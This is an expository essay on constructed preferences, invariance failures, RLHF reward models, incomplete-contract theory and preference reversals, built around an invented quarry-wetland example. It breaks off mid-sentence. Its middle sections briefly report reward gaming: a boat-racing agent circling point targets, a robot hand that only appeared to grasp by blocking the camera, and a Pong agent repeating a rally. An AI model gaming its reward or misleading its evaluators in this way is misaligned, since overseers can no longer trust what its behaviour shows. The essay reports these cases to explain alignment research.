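# Constructed preferences and the valuation of unprecedented outcomes

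## What it means to have a preference before being asked

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question about it, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Psychologists who study judgement and choice developed the idea between the late 1960s and the 1990s, after many experiments in which people's stated preferences changed depending on how the experimenter asked for them. Economists had mostly assumed that people come to a choice with their preferences already in order and that the choice reveals them. The disagreement matters in practice wherever someone acts on what people say they want. Government agencies put money values on clean lakes by surveying the public, doctors ask patients which treatment they would rather have, and companies train AI systems on the judgements of paid raters. Some training methods even ask raters to judge outcomes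 that nobody described in advance.

In an invented case, a town asks an AI planning system how to restore a flooded quarry it owns. The system proposes a living wetland of engineered species: a reed that draws heavy metals out of the water, a floating moss that binds sediment, and a small filter-feeding animal that eats the algae. Neither these species nor any wetland like this one has ever existed. A rater who evaluates the system's outputs reads a one-page description of the proposal, then either scores it from 0 to 100 or chooses between it and an ordinary wetland of native reeds and willows. Suppose she gives it 72.

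The wetland is an *outcome*, something that results from an action and is presented to a person for judgement. It is also an *unprecedented* outcome, since she has never met or judged anything of its kind. Her *valuation* is how good or bad she holds it to be, alone or against the ordinary wetland. An *elicitation* is any procedure that gets her to state or show a valuation, such as asking for a score, a choice or a price. Nobody supposes that she had the number 72 in mind before she was asked. The dispute is over whether she already had something settled from which 72 follows, or whether the page, the scale and the order of her thoughts together produced the number.

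### The two invariances

The textbook theory of choice describes a person by her preferences between options, taken two at a time. These preferences must be complete, meaning that for any options x and y, she prefers x, prefers y, or is indifferent. They must also be transitive, so if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. When both conditions hold over a finite list of options, a theorist can give each option a number, its utility, so that the preferred option always has the higher number, and can then describe her as maximising utility.

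Most arguments about the theory concern those two conditions. In *The construction of preference*, a review of the experiments up to that date, Slovic (1995) emphasised the principle of invariance, which economists commonly take for granted. Its first part, *description invariance*, requires that equivalent descriptions of an outcome give the same valuation. A rater should give a wetland the same score whether she is told that it "removes 90 per cent of the metals" or "leaves 10 per cent of the metals". The second part, *procedure invariance*, requires that equivalent ways of asking give the same ordering of outcomes. If she scores the engineered wetland above the ordinary one, she should also pick it when asked to choose between them.

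Slovic compares measuring preferences to weighing stones, using an example from a 1988 paper he wrote with Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath. One can find the heavier of two stones by putting them on either side of a pan balance and seeing which side goes down, or by weighing each separately on a sliding scale and comparing the readings. The two methods give the same order, and that agreement is a good part of our reason for saying that the stones have weights. A choice resembles the pan balance, and a score or a price resembles the sliding scale.

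Without both invariances, the theory no longer has a single set of preferences to describe. Suppose the rater scores the engineered wetland 72 and the ordinary one 65, but chooses the ordinary one when she sees them together. Her scores imply that the engineered wetland has the higher utility and her choice implies that it has the lower, so no single utility function fits both. A theorist could give her one function for scoring and another for choosing, but then there is no longer any fact about which wetland she prefers, only about which she prefers under each procedure. Description makes the problem worse, because a wetland can be described in endless ways and each description might need its own function.

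Small random variation in a person's answers is compatible with her having a preference before being asked. If she says 72 on Monday and 69 on Tuesday, a theorist can treat the difference as error around one underlying value. An invariance fails when the wording or format of the question shifts answers in a consistent direction. Averaging more answers measures this shift more precisely but does not remove it.

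Some psychologists think it was never reasonable to expect description invariance. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, hold that people's likes and dislikes attach to mental representations of things. Two descriptions of one wetland can produce two representations, so on this account it is not odd for a rater to feel differently about each.

### Three umpires and a range

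In 1990, Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler gave the best-known statement of the alternatives, which Slovic uses to open his review. They compared three views of values to three baseball umpires. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them. On the matching view, values exist as body temperature does, and people perceive and report them as best they can, perhaps with bias. The second says he calls pitches as they are. On that view, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says that pitches are nothing until he calls them. On his view, people commonly construct their values while answering, so they had no earlier value that the answer could report correctly or incorrectly.

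The three views have different consequences for the rater's 72. If her valuation is like a temperature, a developer who distrusts the number should measure again by several methods and correct for known biases. If it is like the multiplication table, one careful question is enough. If she constructed it while answering, repeated measurement won't bring the developer closer to what she thought beforehand, and the choice of question partly determines the answer. Tversky and Thaler judged that the research fitted the constructive view best. Slovic agreed, but he applied the view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environments. People who cite him sometimes omit this restriction. His claim clearly covers an engineered wetland, but it doesn't imply that a lifelong tea drinker constructs her preference for tea each morning.

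Slovic's main evidence was the preference reversal, in which a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. Because different procedures order the same options differently, he asked "how can preferences be defined and in what sense do they exist". The question goes back to the 1988 paper, and Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, quote it in its earlier form. It matters because economists had defined a person's preferences as whatever her choices and prices reveal, and when those disagree, the definition gives her two conflicting preferences. Slovic and his collaborators declined to treat choice as the true preference and price as a distortion of it. They described people as "overpricing" certain bets but added that the label did not make choice the true preference.

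In 1991 Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a range of possibilities for how fully people's values are formed before they are asked about them. At one end, people have fully articulated values and a ready answer to any question an investigator might think of. At the other, they have a few basic values and must infer their answers to specific questions, except on matters familiar enough for them to have settled. Between the ends, people have firm views on some aspects of a question and none on others. Fischhoff complained that whole disciplines, such as survey research and economics, start from different places on this range and so run different risks of reading too much or too little into what people tell them.

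The basic-values view gives the most detailed account of what the rater might be doing. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation. They must work it out from more basic values, looking for cues in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. Our rater may care about clean water and living things, and dislike risks that nobody can undo. She had these concerns before she opened the page, but she may not have settled how to weigh them against each other. She might arrive at 80 if she thinks first of clean water, and at 40 if she thinks first of the filter feeder escaping into the river, and both numbers would express her own values.

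Gregory and colleagues also order goods by how much experience people have of buying them, from groceries through appliances and cars to homes. Air quality, wilderness and endangered species are not sold in any market, and for these, they argue, there may be no link between what people value and an amount of money. People can value wilderness strongly and still have no dollar figure for it, and the same could be true of a figure on a scale from 0 to 100.

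### What would show that the valuation was there already

To find out whether the rating of 72 reflects a valuation the rater already held, one can ask her again later, reword the description, change the format of the question, or compare her answer with her later choices. The logic behind such checks, as Gregory and colleagues state it, is that if a method measures what it claims to, variables that should not affect the result will not.

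All of these checks look for stability, which is only part of what people mean when they deny that a preference is constructed. *Values and preferences* (2011), a review article, separates two senses of the word. A constructed preference can be one that changes with context, or one that a person calculates at the time of judgement. A preference can be constructed in the second sense and still be stable. Most adults have no stored answer to 17 times 24, yet they will say 408 this week and next, whether the question comes in words or figures, because they work it out by a dependable method from things they know. A rater might value wetlands in the same way. The checks can detect a valuation that shifts, but they cannot distinguish a stored valuation from one that the rater works out afresh by the same route every time. For training an AI system, that difference may not matter much, provided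 the route really is the same.

The simplest way to check whether a person has a settled valuation is to ask her again after a month. A large change in her answer is evidence against one, though she may have learned something in the meantime or paid little attention the first time. A matching answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because she may remember her first answer and want to be consistent, or the same page may prompt the same thoughts. A longer gap makes her less likely to remember, but it also gives her more time to change her mind.

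Rewording a question is a clean test of whether people already have a preference only when both descriptions plainly carry the same information, which can be hard to judge. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* reports three experiments on how much people care about values such as benevolence and power. The experimenters sometimes gave the name of the value ("benevolence") and sometimes a set of items standing for it ("helpful, honest, forgiving"), which earlier work across 21 countries had validated as representative. In all three experiments, people's answers agreed less when the labels alternated. That could mean that people had no firm view. The experimenters think the labels led people to interpret the values differently, in which case it was sensible for their answers to change. A rater might likewise interpret "engineered species" and "genetically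 modified organisms" differently.

Studies that change the question format have produced mixed results. Kahneman and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged 37 environmental and other public problems, each with a proposed intervention. Some visitors said how much they would pay, some how strongly they supported the intervention, some how much satisfaction a contribution would give them, and some how important the problem was. The rankings of the problems were similar across the four formats, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. These correlations are close to the highest that could be expected, since the reliability of each measure was between 0.85 and 0.90.

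The study cannot show that any one person would have given matching answers in every format, because each visitor answered in only one and the correlations are between group averages. Still, the agreement looks like good evidence that the formats all measured the same thing. Kahneman and his co-authors explain it without supposing a prior preference of the kind economists assume. They write each answer as X = A + S + e, where A, which all the formats share, is a feeling for or against the thing, S is specific to the format, and e is error. In their data, A accounts for most of the variation. But they take this feeling to be automatic, and a feeling that arose on reading a headline about the peregrine falcon would produce the same agreement whether or not the visitor had ever thought about falcons.

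Gregory and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which people rated the loss to society from a death from each of 34 causes by saying how many times greater or smaller it was than a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The multipliers hardly differed. The averages for a death from alcohol were 0.91 and 0.89, and across the 34 causes the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. So the groups agreed on which deaths were worse and by what ratio, but the implied cost of an alcohol death was about $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. If these people had a valuation before they were asked, it was of causes of death relative to one another, with no sum of money attached.

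Even two methods meant to measure the same price can give different results. *Unpacking privacy* cites an experiment in which Benndorf and Normann elicited the price of people's personal information through a kind of auction and through a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and got significantly different values.

The remaining test is later choices, which many people would regard as the real one. Even without data on those choices, the evidence can be discouraging. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed about 800 adult patients in family practices about end-of-life care. Living as long as possible and being as comfortable as possible both received a median importance of 10 out of 10, although treatment often has to sacrifice one for the other. Some of the importance ratings were almost unrelated to the treatment patients said they wanted. Because both kinds of answer came from one questionnaire,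 the study tested whether patients' statements were consistent with each other, not whether they matched what patients later did.

The test of later choice hardly applies to the wetland. Gregory and colleagues note that economists would like to check stated values against market prices, and that survey methods roughly match prices where both exist, but that agencies use the surveys where there is no market. An unprecedented outcome is even harder to check, because the rater can make no real choice about the engineered wetland until someone builds it. By then she may have walked round it, smelled it and read about it in the local paper, so if her choice contradicts her rating of 72, the visit may have changed her mind. A choice is also another way of eliciting a preference, with its own format, so a mismatch does not by itself show that the score was wrong.

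Failing any of these checks does not show why answers are unstable, and researchers have variously attributed the instability to preferences that are missing, constructed, undiscovered or imprecise. *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist Approach* (Fischhoff, 1997), a progress report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes an attempt to improve the questions by giving citizens a fully specified one about a river clean-up, with supplementary analyses to consult. People took part willingly and asked sensible things of the analyses. Their answers still showed only a mixed pattern of the sensitivities and insensitivities that a valid measurement should have, which left the same ambiguity about the cause.

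### How raters' answers become a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer turns such answers into numbers and trains an AI system on them. The system produces two outputs for the same request, here two plans for the quarry, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks, from many raters and requests, to train a second model, called the reward model. It takes in a request and an output and returns a single number, u. Training adjusts the reward model until the differences between its numbers fit the picks as closely as possible. (Where raters give scores, the developer can train the reward model to predict the score directly.) The developer then trains the original system to produce outputs that get a high u, using the reward model in place of the raters, even on outputs that no rater saw.

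The usual link between the numbers and the picks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B))

Here exp(u) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power u. If the engineered wetland has u = 2 and the ordinary one u = 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability that a rater picks the engineered wetland is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Values of 7 and 6 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training estimates that difference from the raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters pick the engineered wetland, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is very nearly 1.

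The formula gives each outcome a single u, which stays the same whatever the other option is, whoever is asking, and however the question is worded. It therefore assumes both kinds of invariance and a form of transitivity. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73, then A must beat C with probability 0.88. If raters favour A over B, B over C and C over A, the formula can fit that pattern only as noise.

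The reward model also treats every other source of variation in the picks as noise. Raters could pick the engineered wetland 73 times in 100 in three different ways. Every rater might waver, and pick it about three times in four. Or 73 raters might be firmly for it and 27 firmly against. Or half the raters might read a description that opens with the clean water, and pick the wetland 95 times in 100, while the other half read one that opens with the untried species, and pick it 51 times in 100. The third case is a failure of description invariance. All three produce the same pooled records, so the reward model learns the same difference of about 1 from each.

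A developer can distinguish the third case from the others by using several descriptions and recording which one each rater read. With a single description, whatever its wording and format add to the answers (the S in Kahneman's sum) becomes part of u and cannot be separated out. The engineered wetland receives a value whether or not the raters had a view of such things beforehand.

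## The argument that payoffs can be judged even when situations cannot be described

Developers rely on raters because nobody can write down in advance how good every possible outcome would be for a task as open-ended as restoring a quarry. Economists who study contracts face a similar difficulty. When two parties sign an agreement about something they will do in three years, the best action depends on circumstances that neither can list now. Some of these economists have concluded that the parties lose nothing by being unable to describe the possibilities beforehand, if they can forecast how well off they might be and will know what each possibility is worth to them when it arrives. They have proved this as a theorem with explicit conditions, which help identify what a developer assumes when asking people to rate outcomes.

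### Contracts with numbers in place of actions

Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, loosely calls a contract incomplete when its terms depend less on how the world turns out than the parties would like. For example, a town that hires a firm to restore a quarry in three years' time would like the contract to specify a design for each set of circumstances. The contract may not do so because a court could not check the circumstances, because nobody can foresee or describe them, or because writing them all down would cost too much. Someone then has to decide what happens in the circumstances the contract leaves out, and economists have used incomplete contracts to explain why ownership matters.

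Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that parties who cannot describe the future need not be worse off for it. Economists call this result the irrelevance theorem. In the theorem, a *state* is a full description of the circumstances in which someone acts, which here covers the designs the firm could build and what each would be worth to each party. A *payoff* is the value of an outcome to a party, whatever the outcome's physical form.

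If the parties could describe every state, they would write a complete contract, naming an action for each one. If they can't, but can still forecast their possible payoffs, they can number the actions they will one day have, without knowing what those actions are, and attach payoffs to the numbers. The resulting *number-based* contract specifies a number and a sum of money for each possible table of payoffs. Once the state occurs, the parties supply a "deciphering key", which matches each number to a physical action. Since they care only about payoffs, they lose nothing by leaving the physical details until then.

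A court can see which designs are feasible, but not what they are worth to the town or cost the firm, and either party may gain by misreporting these values. Maskin and Tirole therefore add a mechanism, a set of rules for making and contesting claims, under which telling the truth is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

### A quarry contract with two states

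In a hypothetical contract between a town and a firm, both parties expect two designs to be available in three years but cannot say what either will be. They know that the payoffs will follow either table A or table B, with equal probability. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| State | Design number | Worth to the town | Cost to the firm | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
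| A | 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The firm and the town agree that in state A the firm builds design 1 and the town pays 60, and that in state B the firm builds design 2 and the town pays 45. The town gains 40 in A and 15 in B, and the firm gains 20 in A and 25 in B. The average joint gain is 50. Describing both designs in full could not have raised it, because the contract already picks the better design in each state. The average would be 35 if the firm always built design 1 and 40 if it always built design 2.

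After three years, the state is A. Design 1 turns out to be a bed of engineered reeds and design 2 a raft of floating moss. The firm is tempted to claim that the state is B, meaning that the reeds would cost it 90. It would then be paid 45 to lay the moss, which costs it 20, and so gain 25 instead of the 20 it would earn by telling the truth. The town would get 15 instead of the 40 it should have had.

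The contract lets the town challenge the claim, using a scheme from Maskin's 2002 paper. A challenged firm pays the town a fine of 100, then chooses between building the reeds for 65 and building nothing for no payment. A firm whose costs were 90 would refuse to build, because it would lose 25. This firm's costs are 40, so it gains 25 by building, which reveals that it lied. After the fine, it is 75 worse off than if it had never signed. If the town challenges an honest firm, the firm refuses the job, and the town must pay 200 to a third party after receiving only 100. So the town challenges only lies, the firm expects this and tells the truth, and nobody ever pays a fine.

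The firm might instead admit that the state is A but swap the key, calling the cheap moss "design 1". The town can catch this in the same way, by offering the firm 30 to lay the moss. The firm would refuse if its cost were 40, as it claims, but accept if its cost were really 20. Maskin and Tirole's full mechanism also lets a party contest the list of feasible designs, which a court can check, and any false claim about that party's own payoffs.

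### The conditions

The town and the firm agreed, when they signed, on which payoff tables were possible and how likely each was. Maskin and Tirole concede that this shared forecast is a strong assumption, though common in the field. They conjecture that parties who disagreed about the odds would write a different contract but would still lose nothing by being unable to describe the designs.

Both parties must also learn the state once it occurs. The town could challenge the firm only because it knew that the reeds cost 40. Here too, Maskin and Tirole conjecture but do not prove that the result extends to cases where one party knows more than the other.

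A further condition is *welfare-neutrality*. If two states differ only in ways that affect nobody's preferences, the contract must give the parties the same payoffs in both. Maskin and Tirole illustrate what goes wrong without this condition using the example of a worker who makes a widget for a customer. The widget comes out blue if the worker makes an effort and red if he shirks. Effort makes high quality likelier but does not guarantee it, and nobody cares about the colour. Had the parties foreseen the colours, the customer could have paid for blue, and the worker would have run no risk from bad luck with quality. If they did not foresee them, no mechanism can get the parties to reveal the colour afterwards, because nobody's preferences depend on it. The worker's pay then has to rise with quality, so he bears that risk. Maskin and Tirole say that nearly all the models of incomplete contracts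 they know of avoid this problem.

Finally, the parties must be unable to renegotiate, or else they must be averse to risk. Suppose the firm has lied, the town has challenged, and the firm is choosing whether to take the reed job. If it refuses, the town owes 200 to an outsider, so both parties would rather cancel the contract and split the money. The firm gives up 25 by refusing and collects 100 from the split, so it refuses. The town ends up with nothing, whereas it would have had 15 if it had not challenged the lie. It therefore never challenges, and the firm is free to lie. Maskin solves this by replacing the 200 with a gamble between the two parties. If a challenge fails, a coin toss decides whether the challenger pays the other party a large sum or receives one. The other party gains nothing on average, so it has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. A risk-averse challenger still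 wants to avoid the gamble, and the stakes can be set high enough to deter unfounded challenges.

Maskin and Tirole did not expect anyone to sign such a contract. They were addressing economists who assumed in their models that people foresee their payoffs well enough to plan investments, yet explained the gaps in contracts by people's inability to foresee the future. If people are as rational as these economists assumed, that explanation fails.

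### Reward functions as contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares training an AI system to writing a contract. In reinforcement learning, the designer gives the system a reward function, which assigns a value to every action in every state. This resembles a contract that promises an employee a reward for every action in every circumstance, and it goes wrong in similar ways. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

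Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the causes of incomplete contracts to the causes of misspecified rewards. Neither contract drafters nor reward designers can think of every contingency, and both drafting and engineering are costly. Contracts omit some facts because a court could not verify them, and systems omit some rewards because nobody yet knows how to make a machine learn them. Parties sometimes leave a gap deliberately, planning to renegotiate when they know more, just as designers plan to revise a reward. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

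They mention learning from human feedback as one response to the limits on what designers can specify, but they put their own hopes in systems that can work out a community's norms. For example, a removal worker paid by the box walks round a vase that her contract never mentions, because she knows how people would react if she broke it.

The theorem suggests a more direct way to deal with the gaps, and Maskin and Tirole mention a contract that already comes close to a rating procedure. A buyer will need one particular good, worth v to her, and any other good will be worth nothing. Nobody can say in advance which good it will be. When the time comes, the seller describes a good, and the buyer either accepts it and pays v or rejects it and pays nothing. The parties never have to describe the future, because the buyer judges only the good she is offered. Similarly, a developer who asks raters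 to judge a system's outputs lists no states in advance. She waits to see what the system produces, and the raters' answers supply the payoffs.

### The backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach into modern AI training. The researchers wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. One task was to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do backflips. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that he could not compare them. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to the answers and trained the robot against it, collecting new comparisons as the robot's behaviour changed. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour,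 the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the robot they trained on it moved less elegantly than the one trained on human feedback. DeepMind (2017), which collaborated on the work, stressed that a person no longer had to specify the goal in advance.

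The researchers concluded that people need to keep making comparisons while the system learns. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, such a system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

The backflip is good evidence that people can judge what they cannot specify. It is weaker evidence about unprecedented outcomes, because the person judging already knew what a backflip was. Christiano and colleagues describe starting from a goal stated in ordinary language, and for the backflip they gave the feedback themselves. Only the robot's ability to do it was new. The same is true of a later extension, *Preference Transformer* (2023), which taught Hopper a double backflip from 300 human queries. Its reward model could track the number of rotations by taking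 earlier movements into account, but the people judging the clips could already count them.

### Three premises

For outcomes that nobody has described in advance, the case for ratings rests on three premises.

1. The developer can show a person the outcome.
2. Once the person has seen it, she has a valuation of it.
3. Her answer reports that valuation.

If all three claims are true, the developer can collect payoffs without describing any states. Each claim can be false on its own, and they play different roles in the theorem.

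Showing the outcome is the easiest of these to take for granted. In the quarry contract, a court can check which designs are feasible, and both parties know what they are dealing with. A rater may see much less. OpenAI reports that a robot meant to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Christiano and colleagues suspect that their system failed to clear the first level of Qbert because short clips of the game are confusing to evaluate. A one-page description of a wetland leaves out far more, including the smell and everything that happens over the following twenty years. In each case the rater lacks evidence, and better evidence could fix the problem.

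In the theorem, the fines and challenges ensure an honest report. Raters face no such check, because no one else knows a rater's payoffs well enough to contradict her. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a person's answer was random. They also asked for comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. These are sensible protections against slips, but they would not reveal whether the question consistently influenced the answer.

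A mechanism with fines would not fill this gap either. The town tests the firm's honesty by comparing its stated cost with a later choice, and this test is fair only if an honest party's statements and choices agree. Suppose a resident sincerely prices the engineered wetland above the ordinary one and then, just as sincerely, chooses the ordinary one. She would count as a liar under the mechanism's rules. Maskin and Tirole's proof therefore relies on procedure invariance, which holds automatically for the rational parties in their model.

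The theorem assumes the remaining premise, that the person has a valuation once she has seen the outcome. Its definition of a state includes each party's payoff from every action. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they could not compare two clips, but left those pairs out of the data. The reward model therefore learned nothing from those judgments, and still assigned a number to each clip. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give another reason to doubt the premise. They argue that where a community has norms about an action, a person's preference comes from working out how others would react, so it is "not a primitive of choice". With a new kind of organism in a new kind of wetland, there may not yet be any common reaction for her to work out.

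### Unknown payoffs and unsettled payoffs

Rating an outcome after it has occurred does remove the theorem's most doubtful requirement, that people forecast their payoffs. The town and the firm needed such a forecast because they had to agree on terms three years ahead, and Maskin himself allows that this may be too much to expect of people. A rater can judge a page without having known beforehand what the system would propose or how much she might like it.

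A form of forecasting is still needed, because the reward model has to predict the value of outputs that no rater saw. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and describes RLHF for language models as an incomplete contract. The reward function reflects people's values only in the scenarios that designers or raters supplied, and it may fail in others. With ratings, its coverage depends on which outcomes raters saw instead of which states a designer thought of.

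The argument still requires that payoffs be settled when the outcome arrives. A person may be unable to say what an outcome is worth to her either because she does not know her payoff or because she has no settled payoff. These two cases are easy to confuse, since both can produce the same hesitation and changes of mind.

Suppose the rater would dislike the wetland's smell if she stood beside it, but she can't tell this from the page. Her payoff is fixed, but she doesn't know it. The theorem handles this kind of ignorance well if it ends when the outcome arrives. Maskin and Tirole's approach covers parties who know exactly what the possible actions are but not how much they will enjoy them, since this is simply uncertainty about which state will arise. Ignorance that lasts after the outcome has arrived is harder to handle, because in the proof both parties learn the state before they report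 anything. A rater who has read one page and never visited the wetland may not have learned it.

Now suppose that her score would be 80 or 40 depending on which of her concerns came to mind first, and that nothing about her or the wetland makes either order of thoughts the right one. Then there is no fixed payoff for more evidence to uncover, and the theorem does not apply. Counting the order of her thoughts as part of the state would give each state a definite payoff, but the theorem still would not apply, because it assumes that the state arises before the mechanism draws it out. Here the question she is asked helps to decide which state arises, so different questions could draw out different payoffs, each honestly reported.

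If a rater changes her score, that does not show whether she had a settled view beforehand. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) points out that when someone has not thought of a possibility, even an uninformative remark can change her decision. If the rater is told that the filter feeder might or might not escape, her score may fall, although strictly she has learned nothing. She may already have had a settled view of escapes but not thought of them, or she may be giving weight to whatever was mentioned last.

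### Wanting to keep options open

One defence of payoffs without described states does not depend on asking for ratings. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a route to work, who does not need to foresee roadworks or ambulances if she has a good estimate of how long each route takes. It is harder to show that a person has such estimates when she cannot say what they are estimates of. The economist David Kreps proposed a way to do this in papers of 1979 and 1992, which Dekel and colleagues survey, by looking at how much people want to keep their options open. A person who knows that something unforeseen may happen will want to leave part of her choice until later, and the options she keeps show what she thinks could turn out to be valuable.

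Take three restoration designs, c, d and e. A resident chooses today between *menus*, which are lists of the designs from which the town may choose next year. She prefers any menu of two to any menu of one, and all three to any two. Kreps proved that, if her preferences between menus meet certain axioms, she behaves as if she had in mind a set of future states, with a payoff for each design in each state, and expected to pick the best available design once she knew the state. The value of a menu is then the sum, over the states, of the highest payoff on the menu:

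V(menu) = Σ_h max_b U(b, h)

Here h runs over the states, b runs over the designs on the menu, and U(b, h) is the payoff of design b in state h. Three states are enough to represent the resident's preferences, with a different design worth 1 in each state and the other two worth 0. A menu of one design then has a value of 1, a menu of two designs has a value of 2, and the menu of all three has a value of 3, which matches her preferences. Her choices imply this table of payoffs although she has described no states. If adding a design to a menu made no difference to her, it would mean that she could not imagine the extra design ever being the best.

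Dekel and colleagues give another table that fits her choices equally well. The payoffs of c in the three states are 2, 1 and 0, those of d are 0, 2 and 1, and those of e are 1, 0 and 2. Single designs now have a value of 3, pairs 5, and the full menu 6, so the menus are ranked in the same order. A six-state table that combines the two also fits. Nobody can therefore tell from her choices which futures she has in mind, or even how many. Dekel and colleagues partly solve this problem in a companion paper by letting menus contain lotteries over the designs. If the payoffs obey the usual rules for valuing lotteries, the set of states is unique, apart from some technical qualifications.

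The method still does not give the probability of each possible payoff, which the irrelevance theorem needs. A state with probability one-third in which a design is worth 1 adds as much to the sum as a state with probability one-sixth in which it is worth 2. Choices between menus cannot distinguish the two cases, and Dekel and colleagues accept that the probabilities in such a model have no meaning. They add that nobody had yet extended the model to several people, as a contract would require. They also think it inappropriate to assume that people correctly anticipate their payoffs when contingencies really are unforeseen, although they doubt that dropping the assumption would change much.

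For the rater and her wetland, the more serious problem is that the table is only an "as if" description. In their example, Dekel and colleagues assume a person who cares only about the length of the menu. She has no thoughts about the future, yet the method assigns her three future states and a payoff for every design in each. A resident who knew that her opinion would depend on how the council worded next year's question might also want to keep all three designs available. Her preference for the longer menu would look exactly like that of a neighbour who has a settled valuation and is waiting for the facts. The method also needs a list of options to put on the menus, and three years ago nobody could have listed the engineered wetland.

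## Preference reversals: choosing one option and pricing the other higher

The best evidence that people's answers depend on how they are asked comes from small gambles. An experimenter can state everything that matters about a gamble, so nobody has to imagine a smell or guess what will happen over the next twenty years. If people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, missing information cannot be the reason.

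### A safe bet and a long shot

Imagine a roulette wheel with 36 equal slots. One bet wins $4 on 35 of the slots and loses $1 on the remaining one. Another wins $16 on 11 slots and loses $1.50 on the other 25. Psychologists call them the P bet and the $ bet, for probability and dollars, but "the safe bet" and "the long shot" are easier to remember. The expected value of each bet, its average result over many plays, is:

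Safe bet: (35 × $4 − 1 × $1) / 36 = $3.86

Long shot: (11 × $16 − 25 × $1.50) / 36 = $3.85

Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot. Later the experimenter tells her that she owns a ticket for each bet and asks for the lowest price she would accept for each ticket. She asks $3.80 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot.

Her lowest selling price for a bet should be the sum that is exactly as good to her as playing it. The long shot is then as good to her as $5 and the safe bet as good as $3.80. She prefers more money to less, so the long shot must be better for her, yet she chose the safe bet. Choosing and pricing are two ways of finding out which bet she values more, and procedure invariance requires them to give the same order.

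An experimenter could also take her money. He sells her the long shot for $5, lets her swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buys the safe bet back for $3.80. He then has both bets back and $1.20 of her money, and he can repeat the trades. Economists call someone in this position a money pump.

### From the laboratory to the casino

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used this pair, with the amounts in points, and many others like it. In earlier work, they had found that people's choices between bets depended mainly on the chances of winning, while their prices depended mainly on the amounts of money. They therefore predicted that they could construct a pair in which people would choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

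In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair, with no real money at stake. After about an hour of other work, they named a lowest selling price for each bet. The analysis covered six pairs with no bet in common. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and 127 of them always reversed, pricing the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. When choosing, the students also rated how strongly they preferred the chosen bet, from 1 for "slight" to 4 for "very strong". For the safe bets they chose, the average rating was 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not, so indifference does not explain the reversals.

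A second experiment, with 49 pairs and 66 students, asked for the highest price a student would pay to play. Buyers named lower prices than the sellers in the first experiment had, especially for the long shots, which sellers had priced an average of $3.56 above expected value and buyers priced 4 cents below. Reversals were less common than in the first experiment, though 46 of the 66 students still reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the other. Utility theory can be consistent with some reversals when people state buying prices but with none when they state selling prices, yet reversals were more common with selling prices.

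The third experiment was meant to rule out boredom and carelessness as explanations. Fourteen men individually played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings. Each man chose between the bets and priced them three times. Before the last round, which was binding, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to reconsider. Six men reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did.

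| Experiment | People | Price asked for | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real | 32.1% | 4.8% |

The percentages are shares of all the answers in each experiment. If people simply made slips, one would expect the two kinds of reversal to be more evenly balanced. Lichtenstein and Slovic turned this intuition into a test. Suppose that each person truly prefers one bet, that p is the probability that it is the safe one, and that people slip at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Then

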